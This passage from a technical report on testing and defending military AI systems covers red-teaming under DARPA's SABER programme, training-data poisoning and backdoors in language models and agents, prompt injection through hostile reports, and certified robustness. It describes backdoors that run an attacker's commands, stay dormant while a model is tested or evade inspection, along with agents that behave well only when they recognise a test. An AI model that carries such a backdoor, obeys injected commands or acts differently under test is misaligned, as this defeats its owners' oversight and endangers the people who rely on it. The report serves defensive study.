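*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' report to the US Air Force on testing AI systems, calls strong cybersecurity the first line of defence against most attacks on AI, because an opponent who cannot reach the data or the model has fewer options. It adds that ordinary software and network weaknesses may be a larger risk than the newer attacks on AI.

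An opponent can mislead a model by changing the scene it observes, which cyber defence does not stop. The National Academies committee lists camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to do this without entering any computer. It recommends red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks the model as an opponent would, followed by formal tests of the weaknesses it finds. Formal tests can cover only threats that somebody has already thought of, so their value depends on the quality of the red team.

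DARPA is trying to build such a team through its SABER programme. The programme's premise was that researchers had tested attacks on AI under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, which left the operational risk largely unknown. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine different kinds of attack to cause real harm.

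*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation for prospective contractors, describes two nine-month exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself cross-country to a goal while the red team interferes with its perception, and the main measure is the vehicle's average speed. In the second, a drone carries out a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming has cut it off from its human operator, and the main measure is how often it succeeds. The red team may combine physical objects, attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, as long as the combination makes the AI fail.

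This is much closer to the convoy's situation than a leaderboard is. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an interview with Bastian, mentions supply runs as one use for such vehicles. Bastian argues that testers have focused too much on the model and should examine the whole chain, including the surroundings, sensors and data links.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to deal with several sensors at once, and its knowledge of the system also varies across the exercises, from full to almost none. The results could therefore show how much more damage an opponent can do with a captured drone than without one. SABER does not develop defences, but the red team will tell the system's owners what it finds.

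The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights add up to 1. The red team should raise *R* by 20 percent over its starting value by the third of four experiments in each exercise, with a goal of 40 percent by the fourth.

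Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres per hour, so *P* = 0.5, and that *T* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.3. With equal weights, *R* is 2.5. A quicker and cheaper attack, with *T* and *C* both at 0.2, gets the same score if it slows the vehicle only to 16 kilometres per hour. The score is useful for managing a red team, but the convoy's owner needs *P* itself and the conditions under which the team measured it.

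DARPA's page on the programme gives no results. The programme lasts 24 months and accepted proposals until May 2025, so it cannot finish before May 2027. Outsiders may learn little even then, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA must approve every publication.

### From test scores to field performance

Researchers still lack threat models that describe what an opponent can physically do. Limits on pixel changes exclude the painted tarpaulin from the previous section, yet they allow an opponent to adjust each pixel of a drone's photograph separately, which nobody on the ground can do. A realistic threat model would limit an object's size, materials, cost and setup time, and testers would then need an attack that searches all the objects within those limits. Infrared, radar and laser sensors need the same work, and Savva and colleagues note that researchers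 have barely explored how vulnerable these sensors are to such attacks.

The second need is a laboratory measurement that predicts what happens in the field. A simple correction factor will not work, because in the traffic-sign study most attacks did far worse on commercial cars than on the original models, but one attack with a published success rate below 20 percent worked every time on a commercial system. Finding a better predictor requires laboratory and field results for the same attacks on many different systems, and few such paired results exist.

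Field tests alone are a slow substitute. Suppose the convoy's owner has a red team build 20 different disguised roadblocks and photograph each from three heights in three kinds of light. Those 180 photographs count as only 20 independent trials. Even if the classifier recognises the roadblock in every photograph, the earlier trial formula rules out only the possibility that disguises fool it more than 14 percent of the time, and only for disguises that this red team would think of. Computer-generated scenes could supply the 3,000 or so disguises needed to rule out a rate above one in 1,000, but researchers would first have to show that a disguise that works in simulation also works on a real road.

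## Guarding against poisoned data and subverted AI agents

The disguises in the previous section fool a classifier that learned from sound data. An opponent who can poison the training data with added examples can teach the classifier to respond to a chosen trigger, and so doesn't have to search for a disguise. For example, the opponent might add a few hundred photographs of blocked roads, each with a blue tarpaulin in view and the label "clear". The trained classifier could still recognise ordinary roadblocks and pass a test of 3,000 photographs without blue tarpaulins. If the opponent then laid a blue tarpaulin beside the roadblock on the bridge on the day of the mission, the classifier could label the bridge "clear".

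*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on such attacks, distinguishes backdoors like this from sabotage, which makes a model perform worse overall. Performance tests usually reveal sabotage but reveal a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger.

### Why nobody can check all the data

People can look through the convoy's own training photographs, but a general-purpose language model, which the convoy might use to read road reports, learns from too much text for people to check this way. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2.5 million working years to read them.

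An attacker needs to poison very little of that text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens. As models and their training sets grow, auditors have more text to check, but an attacker still needs about the same number of poisoned documents.

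In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this for their backdoor. Hu and colleagues poisoned at most 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. One of their triggers can occur in a user's ordinary request. In 32 tries at each request containing that trigger, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command at least once for 13.1 percent of requests, and the largest (4 billion) for 92.7 percent. Some attacks on the largest model still worked when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned. Poisoned and clean models of that size scored 58.5 and 58.3 percent on standard benchmarks, so a capability test would not have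 exposed the backdoor.

Attackers also have many ways to get poisoned data into training sets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that planted public comments could reach about 0.15 percent of the documents in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Earlier research examined poisoning through Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in one modern training set.

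Filters would have to be extremely accurate to keep such text out. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. According to Banerjee and Aarne, those documents would make up only about 0.0003 percent of 100 trillion tokens. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

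Existing filters are far less accurate than that. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran data from three published attacks through the kinds of filters developers use to select training text. The filters kept poisoned and clean text at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four detectors on data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Most versions of the detectors found no poisoned examples, and the best found fewer than half.

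### Clean data can strengthen poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen a backdoor instead of diluting it. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits. Its training data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all marked with a white patch and labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, adding the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network mistake 9.8 percent of them for a 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

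In the poisoned images, the patch always appears together with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can link the label 7 to either. The clean images show the same digits without the patch and with other labels, which leaves the patch as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model, in which the trigger produces this share of the planted behaviour:

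*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant *a* sets how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task, and *c* sets how strongly it resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3 percent without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

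A language model behaved much as the formula predicts. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list came from a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered Michael in German when trained on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered him in German 72 percent of the time. The lists contained no German words, so nobody could have found the poison by reading them.

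These experiments used small models and covered only fine-tuning, but they still matter to an owner who buys photographs from a contractor. A trial classifier trained on the contractor's photographs alone may show nothing wrong, yet the same photographs may create a backdoor once the owner mixes them with clean pictures of similar roads. The owner therefore has to test the classifier trained on the final mixture.

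### Letting separate models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a defence that works without finding the poison:

1. Divide the training examples into *k* parts. A fixed calculation on each example's contents decides where it goes, so other examples cannot affect its place.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new photograph to all *k* models and output the label with the most votes.

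A planted example enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose the convoy has 1,000 models and adds a third label, "unreadable". For one photograph, 620 models vote "blocked", 300 vote "clear" and 80 vote "unreadable". Each corrupted model can move one vote from "blocked" to "clear", which cuts the lead of 320 by two. After 160 such moves, the vote is tied at 460 each. If ties count as "blocked", planting or deleting up to 160 examples cannot change the label. Altering an example is the same as deleting it and planting another, which can affect two models, so the label is guaranteed to hold against only 80 alterations.

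This method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many planted or deleted examples the system can tolerate and still provably label half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Models | Accuracy | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
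| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Voting works well for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. On harder images, adding models soon reduces both accuracy and protection. Wang and Feizi (2023) found the same in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using 1.28 million small photographs with 1,000 possible labels. Accuracy fell from 52.5 percent with one model to 18.3 percent with 16. If an owner split 3,000 photographs of blocked roads among 1,000 models, each model would have only three to learn from.

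### Why voting does not scale to foundation models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, and its abilities depend on how much data it learns from. If a developer split 100 trillion tokens among 1,000 models, each would get 100 billion, the amount Hu and colleagues used for models of up to 4 billion parameters. The developer would have 1,000 small models instead of one large one, and would have to run all of them for every answer.

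In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting only to fine-tuning. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, and the copies then voted on which software tool to use. In the median test case, the vote withstood 249 corrupted examples. Fine-tuning also raised the share of correct choices from 40 to 67 percent. But a decision took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, and matching the original speed would take hundreds of processors in parallel. All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could corrupt every vote.

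Longer answers are harder to protect because models word them differently, which splits the vote. With 20 models, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee only the first six to eight tokens of an answer, on average, against a single corrupted example. Voting gave more protection in practice than they could guarantee, cutting the highest success rate of an attack on 10 percent of the data from 48.9 to 5.7 percent.

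The guarantees can also improve, because they assume that one bad example is enough to corrupt a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. Under this calculation, ten models on CIFAR-10 tolerated up to 26.5 percent more changed labels than 1,000 models did under the old one. The exact method applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks and only to attacks that change labels.

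Such gains may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper bound on the amount of poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of that bound when its models learn as efficiently as possible. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need fewer training examples.

### Learning during use

Continual learning, one of the AI Forge challenges, gives an opponent a new chance to poison the classifier at every update. The defender has to distinguish genuine changes from injected data, and an opponent can make the two look the same. For example, trucks may drive safely through shallow brown water after heavy rain, so photographs of it are correctly labeled "clear". An opponent can flood a few stretches of road, leave them passable for a month to produce identical photographs, and then make the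 next flood deep. When genuine and injected data look the same, a detector that rejects 95 percent of injected data also rejects 95 percent of genuine changes. The defender needs outside information to tell them apart, such as who controlled the road or how deep the water was.

A patient opponent can get around a limit on the harm from each update by spreading the damage over many updates. If the owner accepts any update that lowers accuracy on a fixed set of test photographs by at most 0.1 percentage points, accuracy could be as much as 5 points lower after 50 updates. Comparing each new version with an old, trusted one would reveal the decline, but only for the kinds of road in the test photographs.

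Voting can also protect a model over time. Wang and Feizi mention a variant called temporal aggregation, in which each model learns from a different period. Suppose the convoy uses 12 models, each trained on one week's photographs, and replaces the oldest every week. An opponent who can inject data for five weeks controls at most five votes, and loses if the other seven models agree. If the owner later finds that one week's data was poisoned, only that week's model needs retraining. However, a real change in conditions also needs seven weeks to win a majority, which is acceptable for a slow change of season but far too long for a new kind of roadblock.

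### Groups of agents

Suppose the convoy has several drones that must agree on which bridge is open, and the opponent has subverted some of them. A subverted drone can stay silent or send different reports to different drones. A theorem from 1980 shows that, when drones cannot sign their messages, reaching agreement despite *f* subverted drones requires at least 3*f* + 1 drones in total. Tolerating one subverted drone therefore takes four drones, and tolerating three takes ten.

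When three of ten drones may be traitors, a drone cannot safely wait for more than seven reports, because the traitors may never send theirs. If the silent drones are honest but slow, three of the seven reports may come from traitors, but the other four are honest and still form a majority. With nine drones, the six reports that arrive might be split evenly between traitors and honest drones.

This protection depends on traitors being few, which is reasonable to expect only if the drones fail independently. If each of the ten drones has an independent 10 percent chance of being subverted, the chance of more than three traitors is 1.3 percent. But if all ten run the same model, and that model has a 10 percent chance of containing a backdoor, one trigger can subvert them all at once. The chance of failure is then 10 percent, whether there are ten drones or a hundred.

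Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying AI from several developers, so that one compromised supplier does not affect every system. Ten drones would need at least four models, because with three, one model would have to run on four or more drones. Models from different developers may still share flaws if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages. They also make some of the same ordinary errors, as tests by Kelly and colleagues showed, so ten uncompromised drones could all mistake a painted tarpaulin for open road and agree on the wrong answer.

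### Agents that read hostile text

A language-model agent that plans routes might read reports from drivers and public websites. An opponent can write a report that contains a command to the agent. The model receives the owner's orders and the reports as one stream of text, so it may treat the command as one of the owner's orders. Developers can train the model to ignore commands in documents, or design the system so that such commands have no effect.

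Training can lower the success rate of known attacks, but it gives no guarantee against new ones. It is also a weak remedy for a model that already has a backdoor. In another test, Hu and colleagues placed a rare trigger in material that the agent read, such as a chat message. The 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1 percent of tasks after the first stage of clean post-training, and on 10.5 percent after the last. That training included examples of safe behaviour but none aimed at this attack, so training designed to resist it might do better.

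A design that separates instructions from data restricts what hostile text can do, however persuasive it is. In the convoy's case, one model could read the reports and fill in a form with only a segment number, a time, and "clear" or "blocked". A separate planner would receive only the owner's orders and the completed forms. A hostile report could still get a segment marked wrongly, but it could not give the convoy a new destination. But the form would also leave out useful facts that nobody anticipated, such as that a bridge can carry only light vehicles.

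False reports need a different defence. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Xiang and colleagues in which a model answers from each document separately, then combines the answers. One hostile report among nine would affect only one answer, but an opponent who wrote five of the nine would still have a majority.

Separation also fails when the trigger is in the owner's own order, which the planner has to read, as in the test where Hu and colleagues' largest model reached 92.7 percent. Restricting the planner's actions still helps, because a planner that can only choose among approved routes cannot run an attacker's command. For agents that need more freedom, DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions should wait for approval, since checking every action in advance could take too long. The convoy's owner could use design to limit what the agent can do and training to reduce mistakes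 within those limits.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results are good evidence only if a model behaves on a mission as it does in a test. An agent that recognises a test may behave well only there, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker can design a backdoor to stay dormant while the developer is testing. If a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and never fails in those, then

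measured failure rate = (1 − *r*) × failure rate when it does not recognise a test

By the earlier trial formula, 299 failure-free trials rule out a failure rate above 1 percent. If the agent recognised 90 percent of them as tests, only about 30 trials count, and they rule out only failure rates above 9.5 percent. The owner cannot tell how many more trials would make up for this, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share it recognises is unknown.

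Banerjee and Aarne think behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. Examining a model's internal workings can often find backdoors that these tests miss, but it takes a lot of resources for large models, and attackers can design backdoors to evade it. The owner can also make tests harder to recognise by replaying recorded missions, but a recording cannot respond to a new decision by the agent. If the agent asks the drone to photograph a segment again, the owner has to invent the picture, and any flaw in it may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

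## Proving that a neural network resists small input changes

Tests cover only the inputs tried, and a model that can distinguish a test from a mission may behave better in the test. A certificate avoids both problems because it is a proof about every input within a stated distance of a given one. Robust accuracy therefore lies between the lower estimate from certificates and the upper estimate from attacks.

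The two main ways to obtain a certificate are randomized smoothing and exact verification. Randomized smoothing has the model classify noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. It works with almost any model, but it certifies the result of this vote, not the model itself. Exact verification calculates what the network can output when its input changes slightly, which is much harder for large networks.

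### Randomized smoothing

Robust conformal prediction averages a model's scores over copies of a photograph with added random noise of standard deviation *σ*. To certify the label of a blocked segment, the software instead classifies each noisy copy and outputs the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an opponent can alter the photograph without changing the winning label. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability *p*₁ and the runner-up with probability *p*₂, the label is safe against every change smaller than

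*r* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *r* is the same Euclidean distance that robust conformal prediction uses, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, *p*₁ is at least 0.9 and *p*₂ is at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. The worst case is a classifier with a straight boundary between "blocked" and "clear" and an opponent who shifts the cloud directly towards that boundary. After a shift of *r*, the share of copies classified as "blocked" is Φ(1.28 − *r*/0.5), which falls to one half at *r* = 0.64. Because such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

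Software has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If the network labels all of 2,000 copies "blocked", the owner can be 99.9 percent confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.9965, which gives a radius of 1.35. If it gives that label to all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91. At a tenth of a second per copy, processing that many takes almost three hours for a single photograph. The convoy has only one small computer, so it can't spread the copies over many processors as a data centre could.

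A radius of 0.64 is tiny for a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an opponent who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by only 0.64/√150,528 of the brightness range, or 0.42 of a level on the 0–255 scale. The opponent could instead change one value by half the range, but not two. Changing 1 percent of the values by half the range gives a distance of √1,505 × 0.5, or about 19, 30 times the certified radius.

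Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and with a certificate, has improved since 2019. Cohen and colleagues reached 49 percent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56 percent by adding adversarial training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures distance differently, as the sum of all pixel changes. It reports a larger gain on CIFAR-10, from 29.2 to 81.0 percent at a radius of 3, with certification nearly ten times faster. The method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, so an owner would want to know how large the approximation error can be.

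Smoothing can also shrink the regions a classifier assigns to its labels and make its accuracy uneven between them, according to earlier work cited in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025). If few images count as "blocked", noise can cause most noisy copies of a blocked-road image to be labeled "clear", so the owner should measure certified accuracy on blocked roads separately.

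### Certificates for patches

Some certificates limit the size of the altered area instead of the distance. Levine and Feizi built one for patches that uses voting, like their defence against poisoned data in the previous section. The classifier labels one narrow strip of the image at a time, and each label counts as one vote. With strips 20 pixels wide at each of 224 positions, a patch 30 pixels wide touches 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 strips. If 165 strips vote "blocked" and 59 vote "clear", the patch can change at most 49 votes, so "blocked" still wins by at least 116 to 108.

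This certificate holds for any colours, any pattern and any position of the patch. It therefore covers the painted tarpaulin, which smoothing cannot.

A real roadblock may also fill only a small patch of the photograph, which is a problem for the convoy. If no patch 30 pixels wide can change the label "clear", a real roadblock of that width can't change it either. The owner needs protection only against patches that change "blocked" to "clear", and the drone has to fly low enough for a roadblock to appear in most of the strips.

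### Bounding every possible output

Exact verification starts from the set of allowed inputs and works out which outputs are possible. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how. Let *x* be a change in brightness between −1 and 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

lead = 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The lead is the score for "blocked" minus the score for "clear", so a proof must show that the lead is always positive. Each neuron is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

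Bound propagation computes the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove robustness, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. If *x* is positive or zero, *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so the bound is the same. These two cases cover every possible input, which completes the proof. When a case stays undecided, the verifier splits it again, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample, an allowed input that changes the label.

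The best verifiers also use sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) never rises above the line (1 + *x*)/2, and max(0, −*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so the verifier can prove that the lead is at least 0.5 without splitting into cases. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the neurons' actual outputs build up from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split. Fifty neurons that could each be on or off give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion.

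### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for finding solutions would also solve a large family of other hard problems. Nobody knows a fast method for any of them. In network verification, the solution is a counterexample, and checking it only requires running it through the network.

Researchers show that finding an input that satisfies given limits on a network's outputs is hard by translating 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition fails only when *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1. The neuron max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. Further neurons can rule out values between 0 and 1,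 because *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) is zero only at the two ends. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes all these expressions zero would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The result concerns the hardest networks and provides little information about typical ones. In the 2026 verification competition, four tools gave the correct answer for all 100 networks that encoded random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

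### VNN-COMP 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won. It combines sloping bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, and it solved 94 percent of the problems. Vibecheck came second with 92 percent, followed by PyRAT with 79 and NeuralSAT with 78. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It received no penalties in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses sloping bounds without splitting, produced 544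 proofs compared with the winner's 1,982, which gives an idea of how much branching and careful engineering add.

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table shows its results on six sets of problems in both years. The individual problems partly differ between the years, so small changes mean little.

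| Problem set | Parameters | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 100% | 100% | 139 of 186 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 100% | 100% | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% | 139 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% | 127 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 95.6% | 80.0% | 0 of 45 |
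| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 123 of 200 |

"Solved" cases include those where a tool found a counterexample, so a high share can mean that the networks often fail. On traffic signs, the set closest to the convoy's task, every solved case in both years was a counterexample, and no tool proved that any sign would keep its label, even when the allowed change was a single brightness level.

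The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the size in the convoy example. The properties ranged from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The organisers of the transformer set had also removed the images that a basic method could verify, so the shares verified don't show how often verification succeeds on ordinary images.

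Time is another limit. The 18 VGG-16 problems had a total budget of six hours on a data-centre machine, or 20 minutes each. At that rate the convoy's 20 photographs could take nearly seven hours.

A new set of problems by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, separates the limits of the verifier from those of the network. He trained six networks to be easy to verify and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the best network labelled 57.2 percent of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3 percent of images, so a faster one could raise certified accuracy to at most 36.8 percent. With changes of up to 2 levels, a wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3 percent, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images, so a faster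 one could raise certified accuracy by up to 14.3 percentage points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench labels 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, so an owner who insists on proof has to accept many more mistakes on such images. That model's accuracy under attack is 75.3 percent, more than twice the certified accuracy of 35.5 percent.

### Answers that depend on the machine

Competition organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof, so they treat a proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found some that changed the output on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first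 under the strict rule, with 190 claimed proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of its answers counted as wrong, and it came last.

A tolerance can also change the problem, because a property that holds under the exact limits may fail under slightly looser ones. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly and ran it in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001 still earned its tool full points but could not overturn another tool's proof, so two contradictory answers could both earn points.

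Some claimed proofs remain unchecked. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's overall winner. But the problem set mostly excludes images with known counterexamples, so very few of its problems could expose a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties on other sets. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

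Rounding errors also affect a network in use. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. A computer using standard double precision cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so if it adds first, it rounds the sum to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A verifier can round its own bounds safely and still prove a property only of the ideal network, which calculates without rounding. The paper argues that this is the wrong target, because the network on the drone adds numbers in a particular order and at a particular precision.

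The difference in rounding is harmless for most photographs. If the verifier proves a lead of at least 0.5 and rounding can shift scores by no more than 0.001, rounding cannot change the label. It can change the label when the lead is tiny or when somebody has built the network to exploit rounding. A malicious supplier could include a sum like the one above, so that a neuron stays off in the verifier's calculation but switches on in the drone's. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is part of a growing effort to include rounding in the certificate. Compressing the network to 8-bit integers may also help, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in memory. The owner would then have to verify the compressed network, since a proof about the original does not apply to it.

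### What a certificate does not tell the convoy

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that people expect too much of certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the label does not change, but it does not guarantee that the label is right or that the input is free of tampering. Their example is a smoothed classifier that gives the same label to every input with a probability of 0.75. If that label is "clear" and *σ* is 0.5, every photograph, including those of blocked roads, gets a certified radius of at least 0.34.

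An altered image can have its own certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the altered image. In the convoy example, the opponent disguises the roadblock before the drone arrives, so the drone never photographs it undisguised. If the classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "clear", the software certifies that wrong label with a radius of 0.64.

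Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory supports using a small radius as a test for altered images, although such images may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary between labels. In their view, the only reliable signal for a user is a missing certificate, which could prompt the drone to take another photograph.

An attacker can make a change that is too small to see but falls outside the certified radius. For example, altering every value in the convoy's photograph by one brightness level gives a Euclidean distance of 1.52, well outside the radius of 0.64. Certificates can also help an attacker, because they show how much an input must be altered before its label can change. Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to certificates, but an opponent with a captured drone can calculate them anyway.

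The main reply is that a certificate still improves security, because it rules out every attack within its limits. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other defences.

Using certificates in testing, where the true labels are known, resolves much of the disagreement. If 60 percent of a large random sample of labelled photographs are both correct and certified, then at least about 60 percent of similar photographs will stay correct under any attack within the radius. An ordinary attack test cannot provide this lower limit. On a mission the true label is unknown, so Cullen and colleagues' objection applies in full.

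The lower limit is useful only if the convoy faces attacks that make small changes to pixels. The opponent in the convoy's threat model places objects on the road, and would have to break into something like the radio link to alter individual pixels. Encryption and authentication would protect that link with less effort, so certificates against small pixel changes add little to the convoy's safety.

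### Larger networks and realistic specifications

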